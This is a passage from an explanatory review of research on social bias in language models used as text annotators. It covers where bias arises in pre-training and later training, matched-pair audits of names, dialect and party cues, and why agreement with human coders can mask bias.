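For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the value for the counter-stereotypical trait from the value for the stereotypical one. Where the corpus linked the group more strongly to the stereotype, the model tended to favor the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training, but from step 2,000 onward it was present on both tests after the researchers accounted for word frequency and sentence length. The timing supports the idea that the model learns bias from associations in the corpus, although the researchers did not change those associations to see whether the model's preferences would change too.

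Other training choices had less predictable effects. Ten versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in random seed had overall scores within 4 percentage points of one another on one test, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 mixtures of training data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents under one quality filter raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Developers therefore can't assume that removing a suspect source or filtering for quality will reduce a particular bias.

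Later training seems to have left the models' representations of stereotypes largely in place. One study disrupted the group word in the input, then replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity recorded on the original input. This restored the stereotyped preference about equally well whether the recorded activity came from the same model or from its counterpart before or after later training. Later training did change the strength of some preferences. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

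These scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences, not from its answers to users. A chat model could still assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence after learning to avoid the stereotype in its replies. Later training could therefore change those replies a lot while leaving the scores stable.

### Comparing the corpus with the output

Researchers can also use open models to compare a training corpus with the finished model's answers. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion word pieces of OLMo's training data. They asked instruction-tuned OLMo models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into rankings. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation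 of 0.80 with the number of mentions and 0.76 with Wikipedia page views.

That figure is high partly because the team chose the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names of each type. Among the rare names alone, the model's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for Wikipedia. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that mentions in the corpus shape these judgments more than real popularity does. Their results support a link to mentions that survives later training, but the comparison is incomplete because they did not report how closely the model's rankings matched Wikipedia views.

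Political stances are harder to trace. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training documents and those in models' answers on eight policy issues. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before later training. But the pre-training corpora were so similar to one another (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own.

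The later training data also leaned left, and more strongly. OLMo 3's instruction data contained about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training corpora. Since both stages could push the model in the same direction, the correlations cannot show how much each contributed.

Gender bias is easier to trace to a training stage because later training pushed in the opposite direction from pre-training. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched OLMo's pre-training corpus for 220 occupations and found only 28 that appeared more often with female than with male terms. They had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than 3 million texts about people in these occupations. The table gives the average distance from an even split between men and women, where 0 means equal numbers and 0.5 means only one gender.

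| Sector | Corpus | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model wrote about women even less often than the corpus did. The final model was on average as far from an even split as the corpus, but in the opposite direction, writing about women more than half the time in most occupations. It still wrote about relatively few women in typically male jobs. Some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts, since the base model received sentence openings and the tuned versions received questions.

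### Biases that later training adds or reverses

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar change in the newer OLMo 3 7B. They asked each version of the model for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap, so the first increase is much better established than the later ones.

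The occupation still had a far larger effect than the training stage. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Later training raised the share of women overall without removing the stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues also looked for the cause of the shift toward women in the instruction data. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words, and most mentions of the chosen occupations were associated with men, so neither count explains the shift. Later training may also explain why tuned models favored women and Black candidates in some hiring experiments, described below.

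Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make the strongest case against pre-training as the main source, at least for attitudes to countries. They gave seven models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China after pre-training, but after later training the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

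Later training moved six of the seven models in the direction the researchers associated with the developer's home country or region. The three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable, although only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. With so few models, this many matching shifts could occur by chance (p = 0.125 in a test that counted only their directions). A test that also used the size of each shift gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

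Qwen's preference extended to invented countries. It favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and disfavored the English-sounding "Bretherland". But when Qwen had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it chose China and the other country almost equally often.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that later training may have created these preferences or only made existing ones detectable with a multiple-choice test. The cross-tuning results give good reason to take the second possibility seriously, since OLMo and T5 also looked nearly neutral before tuning. Tuning Qwen's base model on another company's data could help settle the question, as could tuning another base model on Alibaba's data. If that other model then showed the pro-China preference, Alibaba's later training would be the likely cause.

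*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined biases that a cue in the prompt sets off, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In a single family of models, it found only a weak trace of these biases in the base model's internal activity, and one three to five times as strong after later training. The two stages can also be hard to separate in principle. The paper points out that Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter Qwen2.5's pre-training data and to write some of it. A bias from one model's later training could therefore reach the next model through its pre-training data.

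### What closed corpora prevent

Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models. They can't search the training corpus to count associations, which is why Mozafari and colleagues tested only OLMo. They also can't compare answers before and after later training without the base model, or do cross-tuning without the instruction data. Matched pairs still work on commercial models, but they don't show which stage of training caused a difference.

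Pre-training is a likely source of group stereotypes in commercial models too, given the results from open models and the wide use of web text for training. But the open models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. Commercial developers may also use later training that changes the output more than the open models' later training does.

Someone who only needs accurate labels can measure and correct a bias without knowing where it came from. The origin matters more when they want to switch models or check one model's labels against another's. A bias from pre-training on widely shared web text is likely to recur in a competitor's model, so two models may agree on a label because they learned the same association. A bias from one company's later training is less likely to recur elsewhere, but it could change with the company's next release.

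## Does a label change when only a name, dialect or source changes?

Researchers can use a matched-pair audit to test whether a model would label the same post differently if it came from a different author, which a single label can't show. They write two versions of a text that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name, give both to the model with the same instructions, and check whether the label changes.

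### How a matched pair isolates the cue

In a matched pair, two versions of a text have the same content and differ only in a cue, such as a name, dialect or source, so only the cue or chance can explain a different label. Comparing ordinary posts by two groups would prove little, since one group may get more "angry" labels simply because it posted more complaints. With a matched pair, researchers also don't need to know the correct label. If the cue has no role in the codebook, both versions should get the same label, whatever it is. A matched pair can therefore reveal a gap that stays hidden when researchers compare a model's labels with people's.

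For a yes-or-no label, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The gap between two cues is then

gap = average over all pairs of (label with cue A − label with cue B)

Suppose a model labels 1,000 pairs of texts and answers "aggressive" for 120 of the texts with cue A and 100 of those with cue B. The gap is 2 percentage points. It could arise because 20 pairs got different labels, all in the same direction, or because 100 pairs did, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other. Some researchers report the share of pairs with different labels as a mismatch rate, which would be 2% in the first case and 10% in the second. Only the gap measures a systematic shift, because a mismatch rate also counts random changes.

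In "matched guise" experiments, which sociolinguists used before language models existed, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

### Names

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) audited 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected more than 4 million judgments. The name experiment used 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." In each pair of texts, one had a first name associated with Black, Arab, Asian or Hispanic people, and the other had a White name of the same gender. The models answered 39 yes-or-no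 questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable.

Most of the gaps that Törnberg highlights are between 0.01 and 0.08. The largest average gap was 0.076, in hireability, where all 19 models favored Arab names. All 19 also favored Black names (by 0.031 on average) and 17 favored Asian names (by 0.030), while Hispanic names made almost no difference (−0.001). In field experiments, by contrast, human employers have called back applicants with minority names less often.

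Other labels were less favorable. The models were less likely to call people with minority names self-disciplined, with gaps from −0.026 for Arab names to −0.060 for Black names. They rated people with Asian names as more intelligent (+0.043) but less confident (−0.036) and less sociable (−0.040). In 18 of the 19 models, Hispanic names raised the share of people labeled poor (+0.022 on average), and Black names raised the share labeled aggressive (+0.012).

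Törnberg concludes that the models reproduce racial stereotypes. Much of the pattern fits, but Asian names lowered both self-discipline and compliance, contrary to the usual stereotype, and 18 models rated people with Arab names as less angry. The lower self-discipline scores for all four groups might also have come from something about the White names, such as their familiarity. A version with no name would have helped to test this.

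#### How strong is the evidence on names?

Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, covering 19 models, 39 questions and four groups, so some would look significant by chance. After a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results, 116 remained (3.9% of the tests). That is far more than chance would produce if names had no effect, but the evidence for particular claims is often weak. For example, the gap for Black names on "aggressive" was significant on its own in only one model.

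The other tests don't rule out an effect of names, because the experiment could not reliably detect small gaps in a single model. The totals imply about 750 pairs for each combination of model, question and group. If one pair in ten got different labels, a gap would need to be about 0.036 to pass the corrected threshold, and many of the average gaps are smaller.

Törnberg therefore also relies on agreement between models. If 19 coins were tossed, at least 18 would land the same way less than once in 10,000 tries, but the models aren't independent like coin tosses. Eight of the 19 come from OpenAI and three from Google, and models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. All 19 also labeled the same introductions with the same names, so an oddity in those materials could bias every model in the same direction.

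Törnberg built the name lists from names that another language model placed close to phrases such as "African American person", and some of the results are odd. The Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. The Black list includes young-sounding names such as Jaylen alongside Earnestine, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older woman. The age a name suggests could affect a label such as "gossipy" regardless of ethnicity.

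The introductions also gave the models little to judge. Törnberg describes them as 80 to 200 words long, but the example above has 13. A model asked whether someone who enjoys quiet moments at home is a gossip has almost nothing to go on except the name. The gaps might be smaller for longer posts with clear content, or under a codebook that allows "cannot tell". Missing answers add some uncertainty, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 69.6% of the time.

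Small gaps can still matter in large datasets. A gap of 0.02 adds 2,000 labels for every 100,000 texts, and if the label is rare, the relative change is large. For example, if the share of a group's posts labeled "aggressive" rose from 4% to 6%, that would be a 50% increase.

### Dialect

Törnberg's second experiment compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English, which Deas and colleagues call African American Language. It used 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Törnberg rewrote the standard version of each text with documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't", habitual "be" and double negatives, and kept the content the same. The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry.

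Black names and this dialect can both signal that a writer is Black, but they had very different effects.

| Label | Black name instead of White name | Dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

All 19 models were less likely to label the dialect versions as professional in tone, with gaps from −0.145 to −0.988. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labeled 93.7% of the standard texts as professional in tone and none of the dialect texts. It also labeled 22.0% of the dialect writers as likely to have been in prison and 26.9% as drug users, compared with 0% and 0.4% for the standard versions. The gaps for the confrontational messages were smaller, at +0.153 for anger and +0.091 for toxicity.

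#### Why hireability goes both ways

An employer who tested these models only with names would conclude that they favor Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that later training has corrected, and even overcorrected, the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for, but has left reactions to dialect largely unchanged.

Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split in older models. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, and rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rating rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only text in the dialect, the average stayed very negative, at −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5.

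This supports Törnberg's explanation but doesn't prove it, because neither study measured hireability in the same model before and after post-training. That comparison would show whether the preference for minority names was already there after pre-training.

#### How far the dialect results extend

The largest dialect gaps are too big and too consistent to be chance, even with so few texts. But the 35 constructed pairs may not represent how people write. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more features of the dialect produced stronger stereotypes, so texts built to contain many features may exaggerate the gap for ordinary posts. Törnberg also gave the models texts in both dialects, mixed together in batches of ten. This may have widened the gap, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that direct comparison has that effect. The toxicity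 result, which matters most for moderation, comes only from messages that were already confrontational, so it may not apply to friendly ones.

Hofmann and colleagues used more natural material and showed the models one text at a time. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard English translations, added unrelated tweets in both varieties, and tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a single text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. Given a choice between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

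These results show that the effect extends beyond Törnberg's 35 pairs, although the models are now old and no court decides cases this way.

### Does "professional tone" measure prejudice?

The largest gap, on the label "professional", is the hardest to interpret. Törnberg is right that nothing in linguistics justifies a lower score for African American Vernacular English, which has its own consistent grammar, but "professional" refers to a social convention. Many American employers expect standard English in formal writing, and a model that answers "no" may be describing that expectation accurately. Törnberg's one-line question didn't define "professional", so the model had to use the meaning it had learned in training.

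The convention itself may be unfair to speakers of the dialect. A company can fix that by rewriting its codebook, but the rewrite won't help if the model doesn't apply the new definition.

Labels about the writer are better evidence of prejudice than labels about the writing. A convention about formal English is no reason to think someone less intelligent, yet 16 of the 19 models were less likely to label the dialect's speakers intelligent (−0.179 on average). But the share labeled as educated speakers fell by 0.688, while the share labeled as having attended university fell by only 0.061. The "educated speaker" labels may mostly reflect how the text sounded rather than an inference about the writer's education. The university gap could also be small because the models seldom answered "yes" for either version.

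Informality may also explain part of the gap. Spellings such as "gon'" and "-in'" look casual in any variety of English, and Törnberg didn't include casual texts in another dialect for comparison. Hofmann and colleagues did test other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with artificial errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text could explain the stereotypes, but they tested adjectives such as "lazy", not professional tone.

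A direct test would be to define a professional tone as courteous and relevant to the work, and tell the model to ignore dialect. If the gap between dialects disappeared, the original question had mostly measured a convention about which dialects sound professional. If the gap remained, the model would not be following its codebook, and the case for calling it biased would be much stronger.

### Party labels and named sources

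In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and added either the name of one of four parties or no name. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for…". Two GPT models and two Llama models labeled each version as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

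Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points compared with naming no party. Naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. Naming the center-left Social Democrats had a smaller effect (6.7 points more positive), and naming the center-right People's Party had a weak effect.

In an earlier experiment with the same statements, ten human coders reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two center parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. They report that positive labels for the Greens increased by 45.6 points among the models and 22 points among the people. However, the 45.6 figure is adjusted for differences between statements, and their analysis without that adjustment gives the 13.9 points above. Adjusted figures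 of this kind also tend to be larger for labelers who answer consistently. The size of the difference between people and models is therefore uncertain.

A coder who wants to know what a party intends can reasonably use the party's name, since "modern" may mean something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But a researcher who wants to compare the parties' actual words would get labels that partly reflect the parties' reputations. The models in this experiment are now old. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) examines speaker attribution using posts by Spanish party leaders.

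#### When the author has a nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested other kinds of source. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, which included naming no author and attributing the statement to "a person", "a person from China" or a named AI model.

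When no author was named, the models largely agreed with one another's statements. When the statements were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, rated them 6.2 points lower on average. On international politics, its ratings fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for xAI's Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. On environmental topics, the attribution had no visible effect, so an average over all topics hides most of the variation.

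One example suggests why a score can change with the source. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Grok 2 scored a statement in favor of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system.

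Germani and Spitale argue that the effect came from the models judging whether a statement matched the view they expected from its author, not from hostility toward Chinese people. The examples support this, but a few cases can't establish it for 192,000 ratings. The task was also ambiguous, because a request to rate agreement doesn't make clear whether the author's nationality should count. Instructing the model in the codebook to judge only the claim might reduce the effect.

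#### A cue that affected people more than models

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what these results might suggest. In the study, 505 people read news comments, some of which contained logical fallacies, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw the comments described in one of five ways: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, by AI with human assistance, or with no author given. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same descriptions.

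People rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought AI had, and 2.40 when no author was given. The stated author made little difference to their ratings of sound comments. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two of these three conditions after correction, and the overall effect was small. The results were similar with other prompts and with two additional open models.

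The conflict with Germani and Spitale is smaller than it first appears, because they also compared human and AI authors and found that describing the author as an AI model changed the average rating by less than one point out of 100. Both studies therefore suggest that models' judgments depend little on whether a text is said to come from a person or a machine. Nahar and colleagues also chose fairly neutral topics and asked about logic, where an author's identity suggests no particular answer. They warn against applying their result to every kind of source label, and the result gives no reason to expect that models would ignore a party name in a political statement.

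### Changing the annotator instead of the text

Two other studies of hate speech left the text unchanged and gave the model an identity instead, so they are not matched-pair audits. Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, told each of four models that it was a female annotator, and then that it was not. They repeated this for Asian, Black, Muslim and disabled identities on 3,003 tweets and 998 online comments. Between 1.7% and 12.4% of the labels changed, depending on the model, dataset and identity.

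Part of this could be random variation. Das and colleagues didn't report how many labels changed when they ran the same prompt twice, and that number may not be small. In the Austrian party experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels varied noticeably across ten identical runs (average agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

The accuracy figures also suggest that labels changed in both directions. When GPT-4o switched from "Muslim" to "not Muslim", 8.5% of its labels on the tweets changed, but its accuracy fell only from 69.5% to 67.8%. With two possible labels, about 5.1% of the labels went from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right. These figures don't show whether one identity made the model label more tweets hateful overall.

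*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) used the same approach with 17 models and 5,000 Bangla comments from social media. The lowest mismatch rate it reports is 0.86%, for Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 model between "female" and "not female". The highest is 31.45%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo between "journalist" and "not journalist". A rate that high is hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model.

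A model can have a low mismatch rate and still label poorly. For example, a model that gave every comment the same label would have a mismatch rate of zero. Qwen 2.5 scored only about 0.41 on a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect. Most models wrote explanations that closely resembled human ones on automatic similarity measures, even when their labels were poor, but Hasan and colleagues caution that these measures tend to give high scores to almost everything.

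Both studies show that assigning a role can change a model's labels, so users who don't need a role can avoid the problem by not assigning one. They don't show whether a model treats posts by or about women, Muslims or journalists differently. To test that in Bangla, researchers would have to change the comments rather than the role.

### Which cues matter most?

Dialect has the largest measured effects, especially on style labels, almost all of which can change. Its effects on toxicity labels and judgments about the writer are usually smaller but often exceed those of names. The author's party or nationality can change political labels by more than ten percentage points when it suggests what the author is likely to believe, but may have no effect on other topics. First names usually change labels by a few points at most, and whether a person or an AI wrote the text seems to affect labels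 even less. These rankings are approximate because the studies used different models, questions and scales.

None of these studies changed a username, a profile picture or the people shown in a meme, all of which moderators see every day. Törnberg's names and dialect are specific to the United States, so the results may not apply to a Turkish name in a German post or to a regional dialect of Arabic. The studies also didn't combine cues, for instance by adding a Black name to a text in African American Vernacular English. The separate effects can't be added together, since a name that raises hireability might do so only when the rest of the text is in standard English.

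## How can a model agree with human annotators and still be biased?

Unlike matched pairs, the usual check on a machine annotator requires a correct answer. People and the model label the same sample of items, and the researcher counts how often their labels match. A high score is good evidence that the model can do the task but much weaker evidence that it is unbiased, because the score depends on how many labels match, not on which ones.

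### What accuracy and kappa measure

Accuracy is the share of items that the model labels the same way as the human reference. It can be high even for a useless model if one label is rare. If 10% of posts are toxic, a model that answers "not toxic" every time is 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for such matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would match if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. For the model that never answers "toxic", observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) follows convention in calling kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and treating values above 0.67 as good enough for drawing conclusions.

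Fixed thresholds for agreement scores can mislead when a label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* covers 14 labeling tasks from political science, each with 100 texts that three PhD students and 13 models labeled independently. In four tasks where few texts had the label, pairs of students agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for any number of labelers, was below 0.45. A few disagreements lower alpha a lot when only a handful of texts have the label.

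A fairer comparison is how well people agree with one another. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. The models and the students also had trouble with the same texts. On average, the models matched one student's label on about 89% of the texts where the other two students agreed, but on only 66% of those where they disagreed.

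The researchers conclude that many mismatches come from ambiguous texts or codebooks rather than model errors. This finding doesn't rule out bias, because the tests measure how much labelers disagree, not whether the disagreements favor anyone.

### Do models side with some annotators over others?

Models may reproduce the majority's view of what is offensive. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested this on four English datasets that record who the annotators were. Two cover toxicity, one offensiveness and one the politeness of emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled each text under three prompts, producing about 75,000 labels. The team compared these with individual annotators' labels instead of a majority vote, and used regression to see what predicted a match.

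Annotators' gender, race and education did little to predict whether a model agreed with them. The probability that a model sided with one group rather than the other stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor, followed by the choice of model and then the prompt.

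Part of that strongest result follows from arithmetic. If ten annotators split evenly on a yes-or-no label, a model will match five of them whatever it answers. The demographic results hardly changed when the team left this factor out, so it wasn't masking a larger demographic effect.

A more serious limitation is that the team divided each attribute into only two groups. A model could agree less with Black annotators and more with Asian ones, and the differences would cancel out in the "non-white" average. Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern. They also acknowledge that four such different datasets can't provide clear evidence about bias on subjective tasks in general, and this more cautious statement fits their data better.

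#### How much do annotators' backgrounds matter?

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines the human labels. Six people had labeled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not sexist. The team estimated how much of the variation in the labels came from the tweets, the individual annotators, the language and the annotators' demographics, and attributed 8% to demographics.

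In the detailed results, the 8% is what remains after the effects of tweets, annotators and language, so it includes random error, and the published numbers suggest that it may be entirely random error. The variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and the standard formula for this type of model adds 3.29 for random error. The first three then make up 92.3% of the total, matching the share the team reports, and random error makes up the other 7.7%.

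We can therefore infer little about demographics from the 8%, and some demographic differences were large. For instance, Latino annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.46 times those of White annotators, after adjustment for their other attributes.

The team also gave four models personas that specified gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and compared the resulting labels with the human majority vote. The personas often failed to help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 79% to 78% in English and from 81% to 80% in Spanish. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75% to 77% in Spanish, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 64% to 58%. With only about 350 test tweets per language, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

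A majority vote is also an odd target for a persona. A model that perfectly imitated a group with unusual views would lose accuracy.

#### Why audits can still find bias

These results are compatible with the audits that found different labels for different names and dialects. Brown and colleagues measured whose judgments a model's labels resemble, while a matched-pair audit tests whether the labels depend on who wrote the text. A model could match Black and white annotators equally often and still label too many posts in African American Language as toxic. That would happen if both groups of annotators made the same mistake, or if such posts were too rare to affect the score.

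### When people and models share a bias

Suppose annotators read 100 harmless posts in some dialect and wrongly label 20 of them toxic. A model that labels the same 20 posts toxic has 100% agreement with the annotators, while a model that correctly labels all 100 harmless has 80% agreement. A researcher who chooses between the models by agreement would therefore choose the biased one.

People bring biases to annotation too. In the Austrian party experiment, naming the Greens or the Freedom Party changed the human coders' labels as well as the models'. A model whose labels shifted the same way as the coders' would agree with them more than a model that ignored the party names.

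A more careful statistical test doesn't remove the problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether disagreement among the three labels grows by more than 10%. With their best prompts, 18 models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, but no model passed on a dataset of hate speech.

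Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every test that relies on human labels is limited by biases that people and the model share. They simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If every group's view matters, they recommend running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from each.

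Comparing several models may not expose a shared bias either. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four models, each with five prompts, judge whether 2,459 YouTube replies were rational. Most of the 20 combinations matched the human labels on 84% or 85% of the replies. All 20 matched the human label on about 20% of the replies. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so on only about 4% (0.85²⁰).

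Some replies are easy to label, which explains part of this overlap. But on the remaining replies, the models agreed more with one another than with the human coders. Stolwijk and colleagues see this as a sign of systematic bias. The models differed from the human coders in a shared way, but the result can't show whose labels were right. A majority vote among the models would have kept that difference.

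### When a small group barely affects the average

Suppose 10% of posts are toxic in each of two groups, and a model catches 80% of the toxic posts in both. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts from group A but 14% of those from group B, which writes a tenth of all posts. For 100,000 posts, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
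| Toxic posts caught | 7,200 of 9,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 4,050 of 81,000 | 1,260 of 9,000 | 5,310 of 90,000 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 85.4% | 92.7% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

If the model treated group B as it treats group A, its overall accuracy would be 93.5% instead of 92.7%. The difference is small even though the model is almost three times as likely to flag a harmless post from group B as one from group A. Most of the posts it flags in group B are harmless (1,260 of 2,060), compared with about a third in group A (4,050 of 11,250).

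A typical validation sample would not reveal this. A random sample of 500 posts contains about 45 harmless posts from group B, and the model would flag about six of them instead of two. Sampling error can move the overall accuracy by about two percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 0.8-point drop caused by the bias.

The more accurate of two annotators can be the more biased one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a simulated annotator that flips 15% of all labels at random and is 85% accurate. Another misses 25% of the positive cases in one group but only 1% in the other, and is 93.6% accurate. A researcher who chose by accuracy would pick the second annotator, which is more biased.

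### When opposite errors cancel out

Some researchers check totals instead of individual labels, but totals can be right by accident. Kotte audited three small models for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. One of them, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, exactly the share in the reference labels, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. It made about 68 errors of each kind, so they canceled out in the total.

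If only 10% of the tweets in a collection were hateful, the errors would not cancel, and the same error rates would produce an estimate of about 28%.

All three models labeled too few of the 280 tweets about abortion as opposing it and too many as taking no stance. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9%. Mistral's figure fell to 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and fairness, and rose to 53.9% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

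Kotte interprets this as models softening strong political views. The models may also have missed opinions that the tweets only implied, which would produce the same shift. The evidence comes from one political topic and three old models. Ordinary validation would probably have caught this problem, because the models scored poorly on the task (0.47 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

### When errors cluster around one word

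In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that models and people differed systematically on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Usually four crowd workers had voted on each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half said it was. This made 7.6% of the comments toxic.

Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12.1% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", but 50.9% of those that contained four or more such words. When the researchers judged a single crowd worker against the others, the corresponding rates were 5.9% and 10.0%.

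Comparing comments with matched versions that replaced "you" with "they" tested whether the word itself mattered. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". In non-toxic comments with three words like "you", the replacement cut the share flagged as toxic by 13 percentage points. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless comments raised the share flagged by about 5 points.

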